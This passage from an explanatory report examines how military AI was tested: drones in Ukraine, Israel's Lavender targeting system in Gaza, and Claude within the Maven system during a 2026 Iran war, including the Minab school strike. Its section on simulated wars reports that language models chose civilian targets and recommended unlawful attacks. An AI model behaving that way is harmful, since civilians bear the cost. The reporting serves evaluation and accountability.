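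The V2U, a newer Russian drone, seems closer to an autonomous weapon. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Chinese-made minicomputer with a Jetson module in recovered V2Us, and concluded that the drone navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground. Ukrainian officials said it could also search for and select targets. The hardware is good evidence for the navigation, but analysts would need to recover and understand the drone's software, or observe it attacking without a working radio link, to find out whether it chooses targets on its own.

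Analysts have described the V2U in different ways. The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses a claim in Bondar's research that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. A 2026 CSIS paper states both that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in drones and that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement uses a higher standard, under which a drone receives only a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. A drone that does not meet this standard could still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

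CSIS also writes that the V2U's developers do not face the ethical and regulatory limits that apply in the West, which might let them add autonomy sooner. But they gain much less if the drone often attacks wrecks or Russian vehicles, and Russia has not published the results that would show whether it does.

### Western drones that failed in Ukraine

Drones that did well in tests at home have not always performed well in Ukraine. In 2022, after a multi-year evaluation, the US Army chose a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio for its infantry. In Ukraine, Russian jamming sent Skydio drones off course or cut their radio links. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, acknowledged in 2024 that the drone had not been very successful at the front. The company used the experience to make a later model more resistant to jamming.

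According to the Wall Street Journal, Ukrainian troops stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, in 2024 after it crashed and missed targets. The German HX-2 reportedly had trouble at take-off, which suggests that jamming is not the only cause of failure.

These cases support the view that peacetime tests can mislead. Testers in the United States or Europe cannot easily reproduce Russian jamming, partly because strong jamming near a test range would disrupt civilian aircraft and phones. A drone can also pass an honest test that was not designed with such an enemy in mind, because nobody expected the drone to face one.

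The failures are a better reason to change peacetime tests than to drop them. Testers could jam drones in remote areas, or feed false signals directly into a drone's receiver indoors. Peacetime tests should also easily catch motors that do not start. As with the older weapons, a few well-known failures cannot show how often drones that test well fail in combat.

### Foreign companies that test in Ukraine

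Governments and companies have tried to learn from Ukraine's experience with drones, and so have people linked to drug cartels, according to reports that Kempkey and colleagues cite. In July 2025, Brave1 opened an official route for companies, called Test in Ukraine. Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025) lists drones, electronic warfare equipment and AI among the eligible products. A company can bring its product to Ukraine or have Brave1 organize the trial after an online briefing. The company then receives a report and suggestions for improvements.

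According to DSEI Gateway, 45 companies had applied within two weeks of the announcement. United24 Media's *Ukraine emerges as global battlefield lab for next generation drone warfare* reports that by May 2026 there were hundreds of applicants, and dozens were running tests. Some tests take place at proving grounds in near-combat conditions, and others on the battlefield.

In June 2026, the government set detailed terms for trials in Resolution 829 (Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine, *Зміни, що вносяться до постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, 2026). The company lends its product free of charge, keeps ownership and pays for delivery and disposal. It must provide full safety and operating instructions. A military unit's commander decides whether to run the trial, with approval from higher command. Companies with specified links to Russia or Belarus may not take part.

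Under the resolution, the standard procedure for weapons trials, Resolution 159, does not apply. The unit's report must normally include the performance the manufacturer declared and the trial's results, but it may leave out either or both if the trial takes place in combat. It must still include recommendations on how Ukrainian forces could use the product.

A combat report could recommend a drone without describing how it performed, because soldiers under fire may be unable to take measurements. A foreign buyer therefore can't assume that a product "tested in Ukraine" has a documented hit rate. The company's specialists may also help record the results and complete the technical parts of the report. They know the product best, but they have an interest in a good result.

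Resolution 829 also created Brave1 International, a grant competition that Ukraine runs with foreign governments. A grant can reach 900 million hryvnias, or about $20 million. Winners must test their products in Ukraine, and Resolution 159 does not apply to these trials either. The commander of the unit that runs the trial signs the report, and the foreign partner receives a copy.

Ukraine offers developers data as well as a place to test. Ukrainian developers have trained publicly available AI models on classified combat data. In January 2026, Brave1 and the American software company Palantir opened a data room where approved developers can train models on images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones. In March, the government said it would also let allies train AI models on Ukrainian battlefield data. United24 Media reports that some companies in the Test in Ukraine program also receive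 data.

Combat images could make peacetime tests more realistic. A developer can test a target recognizer on real images of camouflage, smoke and damaged vehicles without sending a drone to the front. But the developer has to keep the test images separate from the training images, or the model may score well on images it has already seen and fail on new ones. The images will also go out of date as Russian forces change their vehicles and tactics.

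### Which exceptions will end with the war?

Some of Ukraine's exceptions are temporary. Test in Ukraine operates only while martial law is in force. The Ministry of Defence has also suspended flight rules for single-use drones and many small ones until three months after martial law ends, according to its *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*.

From March 2023, Ukraine's government had to renew its pilot project for buying Ukrainian drones every year. It has since made the project a permanent procedure because uncertainty about renewal made it hard for manufacturers to plan, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*. This is a clear case of a wartime exception becoming standard practice, but it concerns how the ministry buys drones, not how it tests them. Ukraine could keep the faster purchasing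 after the war and still require more independent tests.

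## How were Israel's targeting systems in Gaza checked?

Israel has used AI in Gaza to suggest targets, whereas in Ukraine AI mostly helps a drone reach a target that a pilot has chosen. Intelligence officers who used one Israeli program, Lavender, say the army checked a few hundred of the program's results about two weeks into the war and then let officers act on the rest with almost no checking. The Israeli military denies this.

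The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages.

### Buildings, people and locations

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly proposes buildings and other structures to attack. The Washington Post reports that it combines the results of hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels or rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the army's list of researched targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and the machine generated 100 a day.

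+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, reports that the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The score is an estimate of how likely a person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often can raise the score. Officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target.

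"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them seems to enter a particular place, often the family home. It does not assess whether the person is a militant, so if Lavender has marked the wrong man, an accurate alert still leads the officer to that man's family.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that these programs are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, because a human decides on each attack and carries it out.

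Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses a method called positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the software examples of known militants and data on many people whose status nobody has confirmed, and it looks for people who resemble the militants. Without a group of confirmed civilians, the developers cannot directly measure how often the software flags a civilian by mistake, so they need a separate check.

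### The check on Lavender

+972 Magazine interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Four of them said that one system, Lavender, flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The officers said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, and concluded that it was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its results without examining the intelligence behind them.

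This test used a random sample, which is much better evidence than a collection of successful strikes. But the signals-intelligence Unit 8200 both developed Lavender and checked it, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). The checkers also needed a way to know who belonged to Hamas. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. If the checkers relied on the same phone and address records as Lavender, they may have repeated its mistakes.

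B. said that he later spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to confirm that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women. Listening to a voice was enough. This one remaining check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to a son, brother or other man, which B. said caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Two people told The Washington Post that at the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human-source intelligence that analysts needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation.

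However, practice varied between units. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

The number of targets helps explain the haste. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre early in the war, and that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. If the 300 had divided 37,000 people among themselves and spent five hours on each, they would have needed about seven weeks of twelve-hour days, compared with 41 minutes at 20 seconds per person.

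One officer defended the shortcut by arguing that there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant. That argument depends on how many lives the strikes saved. A senior officer told The New York Times that Israeli leaders believed the country faced an existential threat. That belief would make any delay seem very dangerous. But another officer told +972 Magazine that he called junior militants "garbage targets" because they mattered little in the fighting. If he was right, waiting for a proper check would have done Israel little harm.

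### What does "90 percent" mean?

The figure could describe precision, the share of flagged people who are members. In that case, about 3,700 of the 37,000 flags would be wrong. This is the most natural reading, because the checkers reportedly sampled people Lavender had already flagged.

A sample also leaves some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 members, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 93 percent. Among 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes.

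"90 percent accurate" could also refer to sensitivity, the share of real members whom the program flags, or specificity, the share of non-members whom it does not flag. Suppose both are 90 percent in an invented population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members. The program would flag 27,000 members (0.90 × 30,000) and 97,000 other people (0.10 × 970,000). Only about 22 percent of its flags would be right, because non-members greatly outnumber members.

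| Meaning of "90 percent" | People flagged | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, with the reported 37,000 flags | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, in the invented population | 124,000 | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |

The second meaning does not fit the reports well, because it would imply more than three times as many flags. But a commander who hears only "90 percent accurate" cannot tell which meaning is intended.

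Even 90 percent precision is hard to reconcile with the size of Hamas. At that rate, Lavender would have correctly identified 33,300 members, but the Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for some of the gap, and the estimates may have been too low.

The 90 percent figure may also have applied to a shorter list. B. said that the number of people flagged depended on where officers set the cutoff score, and that on days when they ran out of targets they attacked people with lower scores. At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose that 20,000 people scored above the original cutoff and 90 percent of them were members, and that lowering it added 17,000 people, half of whom were members.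 The share of members on the whole list would fall to 72 percent (26,500 ÷ 37,000). The army would have needed to check a new sample each time it moved the cutoff, and it is unclear whether it did.

The result of an accuracy check also depends on who counts as a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted it as correct when Lavender marked a civil defence worker as a militant.

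### From a name to a house

A strike could miss a correctly identified militant if the information about his location was out of date. One source told +972 Magazine that a man was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Kingsley reports that an attack in mid-November 2023 on a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad killed two women but missed him, because officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier.

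Even if each step is fairly reliable, the errors add up. Suppose that 90 percent of flagged people are militants, 90 percent of the phones still belong to the people listed, and 85 percent of the targets are still at home when the bomb falls. If these errors are independent, about 69 percent of strikes would hit a militant. The sample check covered only whether flagged people were militants.

The army also had to estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger. According to Kingsley, it divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that the same share remained in any particular building. If a quarter of a sector's residents remained, a house with 16 residents before the war would be counted as holding four.

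Sixteen people had lived in the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Two surviving brothers said that relatives had moved in and 52 people were inside when Israel struck it on 16 November 2023. At least 42 of them died. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Because the neighbourhood was largely empty, the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of remaining civilians. Phone service had failed across Gaza a few hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' own phones could have found no sign of them.

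Officers could have found this fault by using drones to count the people in a random sample of houses and comparing the counts with the formula's estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues in November and December to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. American special operations officers also warned repeatedly that the estimates were inaccurate. For at least several weeks, according to internal Israeli assessments, the military did little or nothing in response to its own analysts' warnings.

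The army also learned little from thousands of strikes about how often the software was wrong. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked afterwards whether a strike had killed its target and how many civilians had died. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army dropped this check for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. Eleven officers told The New York Times that reviews rarely tried to count civilian deaths, which made it almost impossible to assess the formula.

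### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful, and that commanders had to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians.

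Some evidence supports the first claim. Sixteen soldiers and officials told The New York Times about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. But a database can contain predictions. In a 2023 lecture, an officer who led Unit 8200's data science centre described software that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, and Human Rights Watch believes the officer was describing Lavender or a tool that uses the same technology. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant.

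The claim about independent verification is harder to judge, because some units can skip a full examination under pressure even when a written rule requires one. The military told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Three officers said that some units had relied on the database alone, but they may not have known what happened to a target after they passed it on.

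The military also told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. This is possible, since tired or grieving analysts also make mistakes, and B. said he trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. To support the claim, the military would have to compare the error rates of analysts working with and without the software under the same rules, and it has not published such a comparison.

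### How much was due to the software?

Many of the deaths in Gaza resulted from decisions about whom Israel could attack and how many civilians it could endanger. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. +972 Magazine's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said it was more than 100 for some senior commanders.

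In 2014, Israel bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad. It first warned the neighbours and fired a small projectile at the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, it dropped a one-ton bomb without warning on the house he was visiting, killing him and 20 of his relatives. Israel already knew who he was, and according to +972 Magazine, the army had not yet approved the sweeping use of Lavender. The change in rules therefore explains the difference between the two strikes much better than a software error does.

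The same applies to a strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October, which killed its target, the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian casualties, puts the number of civilians reported killed at 126 to 143.

People also chose which kinds of building to attack. +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, describes a category of "power targets" that includes residential towers, banks and universities. Sources said the army bombed them to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. By the military's count, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war. Even perfectly accurate software would not have made this policy less harmful.

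The software probably contributed mainly by increasing the number of targets. The new rules made tens of thousands of junior militants possible targets, more than analysts could have investigated in the usual way, and Lavender supplied names almost at once. The software and the looser rules multiply each other's effect on civilian deaths. If software doubles the number of strikes and looser rules quadruple the average number of civilians killed in each, civilian deaths rise eightfold (2 × 4). In this example, removing either factor would prevent most of the increase.

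Israel later tightened the rules. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army had also stopped marking large numbers of junior militants for attacks on their homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because so many homes were already in ruins. But Kingsley found that the rules remained much looser than before the war, which resembles the ratchet Higgs described. It is unclear whether the army restored its requirement for two human sources.

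### Which claims rest on anonymous testimony?

Most of the officers spoke anonymously, and some risked prosecution by speaking. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

| Claim | Documents or public statements | Anonymous testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel helps choose structures to attack | Israeli military website and press release | Several outlets' sources |
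| Unit 8200 scores people by resemblance to militants | Footage of an officer's lecture | Sources of +972 Magazine and The Washington Post |
| Software alerts officers when a marked person enters a place | Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool does this | Sources of +972 Magazine |
| A strike could endanger up to 20 civilians | A military order that The New York Times verified with officers | Sources of several outlets |
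| The sample check found 90 percent accuracy | None reported | Officers interviewed by +972 Magazine |
| Lavender flagged 37,000 people | None reported | Four of those officers |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | None reported | One officer, B. |
| Some units relied on Lavender alone | None reported | Three officers in Kingsley and one soldier in The Washington Post |

The Guardian's article draws on the same six interviews as +972 Magazine's, so it does not independently confirm the 90 percent or 37,000 figures. The New York Times and The Washington Post did their own interviews, which makes the general decline in checking more credible than any single number.

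In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others speak openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified. The second group has less reason to exaggerate the army's faults, though its members could still overstate how efficient the system was.

### Older doubts and new tools

Some of the problems began before the war. The Washington Post reports that Unit 8200 developed Lavender in 2020 and reorganized around data science under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021. The unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who resisted AI. An internal audit found that some language software misinterpreted important slang. Former officials also said that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, so commanders who distrusted the software could not tell which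 findings to question. The war then weakened the checks on tools that the unit had already adopted despite doubts among its officers.

During the war, the army began using AI more widely than it ever had. Kingsley calls the system for finding new targets "unproven". Soldiers also used custom-built facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. A person familiar with the work told The Washington Post that the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members, a problem that testing the facial recognition alone would not have revealed.

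Unit 8200 has also been building a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to answer questions about the people it watches. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The project predates the war but advanced when reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit after 7 October. +972 Magazine reported in September 2025 that Microsoft had since withdrawn some cloud services from Unit 8200.

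The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had deployed it. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said such models often give answers that make no sense. A wrong answer about whether two people had met could make an innocent person a suspect. The military declined to answer specific questions about the model, saying only that professionals use its technological tools in a "rigorous process".

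## How well were language models tested before the 2026 Iran war?

In late 2024, the United States added Anthropic's language model, Claude, to its main targeting system, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Israel's military was still training its own language model at the time. American forces used Claude and Maven together in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By then, an Oxford study had found that other language models chose civilian targets in simulated wars. It is unclear how thoroughly anyone had tested Claude inside Maven.

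### What Claude did inside Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for possible targets, because the armed forces were collecting far more images than people could review. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a satellite company's technology chief estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures.

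Palantir later expanded Maven into a decision-support system that combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. It can suggest which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can choose a target and a way to attack it by clicking on a screen.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how targeting normally works. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units. Maven can shorten some of these steps, though Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target.

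Accounts of Claude's role in this differ. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps other software work together and makes Maven easier to use, but does not recommend targets directly. The New York Times (2026) also reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but says it works with Maven to identify points of interest.

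Claude's role determines what testers should measure. If Claude only passes requests and results between an officer and other programs, testers need to measure how often it garbles or omits something. If it also ranks targets, they need to test its judgement too.

### How many targets did the military strike?

American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Decoder, which draws on reports by The Washington Post and The Guardian. The Post reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, so it is uncertain whether the software proposed everything the military struck. Later accounts sometimes merge the two figures. For example, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the military used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets that day.

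Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Pentagon officials gave a similar figure of 13,000 airstrikes. The two counts may not be quite equivalent, since some targets need more than one strike. Both average about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as average.

Breaking Defense also reports that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) a day. These figures measure how much the military used Maven, not how often it was right. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military target, while news organizations reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

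### What is known about testing before the war

Public accounts of the campaign describe what Maven and Claude did in much more detail than how anyone tested them together. The Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic may have run such tests and kept the results secret. They had time, because Claude had been part of Maven for more than a year when the war began. The war therefore cannot explain the decision to add Claude or any gaps in testing before that decision.

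Air Force Times reports that Maven's image recognition software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, the software was correct less than 30 percent of the time. These figures are from 2024 and do not cover Claude. Maven may have improved since, and even less accurate software can help by searching images that nobody would otherwise see.

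Separate tests of Claude and Maven could also miss faults that appear only when they work together. For example, image software might label a building "possible naval depot, 55 percent confidence", and a language model might summarize this as "naval depot". The label states the uncertainty correctly and the summary reads well, but the officer no longer sees how uncertain the identification was. Testers would have to run examples through the whole system and check what the officer sees.

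Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing once before deployment no longer works for language models because they do many tasks and change constantly. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models makes it harder to test each version. Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those results are probably a poor guide to Maven's error rate, because the questions test what a model remembers from its training, whereas a model inside Maven can consult military data. Its main risk may be misreading that data or relying on data that is wrong.

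Results for Claude may also not apply to the system the military uses next. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over limits on Claude's use and turned to other companies.

### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 by having them act for nations in 90 simulated crises, which were set in three regions and lasted several turns. The study measured how often the models attacked civilian objects and "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military. It also gave their strikes a simulated value for civilian casualties, based on a measure from military doctrine.

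All three models attacked civilian objects in the simulations, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90. An army's choice of model can therefore make a large difference to civilians, even if the army would use each model in the same way.

The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A benchmark of separate questions, such as ARMOR 2025, could miss this because the model starts afresh on each question. Planners in a real war might work with a model for weeks, far longer than any of these simulations.

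Drinkall does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave. Claude was not among the three models tested, and newer versions of all three were available by the time of the war. The simulations let the models choose actions themselves, while officers using Maven are supposed to approve each target. The study compares models with one another, so it does not show whether human officers would have chosen fewer civilian targets in the same crises.

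*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. The researchers removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and experts in military law annotated each scenario. Some scenarios give the model the option of an attack that makes military sense but may be illegal, for instance because the enemy is using human shields.

WARBENCH scores legal behaviour in two ways:

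- Constraint identification rate = constraints correctly mentioned ÷ constraints that apply
- Compliance score = lawful decisions ÷ decisions in which a legal constraint applies

Identification and compliance both need to be scored because a model can state the law correctly and still recommend breaking it. If ten constraints apply and a model mentions nine but follows only six, it scores 0.9 for identification and 0.6 for compliance. A multiple-choice test of legal knowledge would measure something closer to identification.

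Li and colleagues then removed 20 to 80 percent of the tactical information from the scenarios, added contradictory intelligence reports, and compressed some models to fit on small computers like those troops might carry. Compression and missing information both made performance much worse. Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced legal violations.

Small models designed for such computers broke the law in nearly 70 percent of cases, while the best commercial models mostly complied. The 70 percent figure is a poor guide to Claude's behaviour in Maven, because Claude is a large commercial model. The figure is more relevant to a drone or vehicle that has to run a model without a connection to a data centre.

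The commercial models' advantage may come partly from recognizing some of the battles, even with the names removed. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to remember from their training, but their more rigorous check worked only on open models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect.

Only 19 of the 136 scenarios involved wars between states, like the one with Iran, which is too few to show that a model rarely breaks the law in such wars. Li and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready for autonomous use in high-stakes combat. Their results support that conclusion better than a judgement about Maven, where people make the final decision.

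Both studies describe a situation to a model and examine what it decides. WARBENCH's contradictory reports come closest to the problem at a school in Minab, Iran, but there the report that contradicted the military's records never reached the target database.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The site was once inside the base, but satellite images show a wall separating them by 2016. The school also had its own website. According to Airwars (2026), many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children after learning that the school was closing.

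Early reports gave higher death tolls than later ones. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. In April, the county prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156. The dead included 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports had described the school as a girls' school. By October, Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same numbers. The later counts are probably more reliable, especially Airwars' list of names, but a UN communication in July still cited information that at least 168 people had died.

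According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late.

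The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database. When President Trump made the navy a priority of the war, the military needed records that its analysts may have had little reason to keep up to date.

In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A later Bloomberg investigation gives Maven a larger role, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the records still listed the school as an IRGC site, and that Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

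These claims come from anonymous sources. They describe a recommendation, and Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack. The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not select targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). No official finding made public so far shows that AI chose the school, and it is unclear whether Claude played any part in the recommendation.

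The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the school strike in Iran. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, July 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date as of 23 October. The UN mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

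### Did speed prevent anyone from catching the error?

Defense One argues that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could verify them. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't prove that the checks were poor, because many teams can check targets at once and may start long before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites more direct evidence from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's targeting software had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency".

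The opposing argument is that the failure had little to do with AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were also sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and GAO had warned about the database's deficiencies in 2020. A slower team relying on the same database entry could have made the same mistake.

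The school was hit on the first morning of the war, so planners had probably put the site on their list before the fighting began, which suggests they had time to check it. The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

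Staff shortages, which did not begin with the Iran war or with Claude, may also have mattered. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. Shanahan said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

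The arguments about speed and old data are compatible, because a mistaken strike requires both a wrong record and a review that misses it:

mistaken strikes = targets × share with wrong records × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong. A careful review that misses 20 percent of the errors lets through two mistaken strikes, while a hasty review that misses 80 percent lets through eight. If analysts had already cut the number of wrong records to one, even the hasty review would let through fewer than one mistaken strike on average. In this invented example, better records help more than slower reviews. But a commander about to start a war doesn't have time to rebuild an old database, and can much more easily order another review of the first day's targets.

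A standard test of Maven might not have revealed the problem, because testers who used the official database as the answer key would have marked the school as a correct target. To find such errors, they would have needed to compare a random sample of database entries with recent satellite images and public information. If 1 percent of entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one wrong entry. Analysts could have run this test in peacetime, without a language model or a new weapon.

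The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and the military has added more public information to its checks. Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself.

The new warnings also need testing. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are civilian buildings, and the software flags nine of them but also flags 10 percent of the other 990. Analysts would receive 108 warnings, nine of which would be correct. If they ignored earlier warnings to save time, as CNN's sources said, they might ignore these too.

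The Pentagon expanded its commitment to Maven without waiting for the investigation. In a memo dated 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out plans to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was already using the system. By September, the military was also using it for logistics and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Maven had been spreading before the war, so its permanent status is probably due as much to peacetime plans as to the fighting in Iran.

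## Can combat use or human review replace testing?

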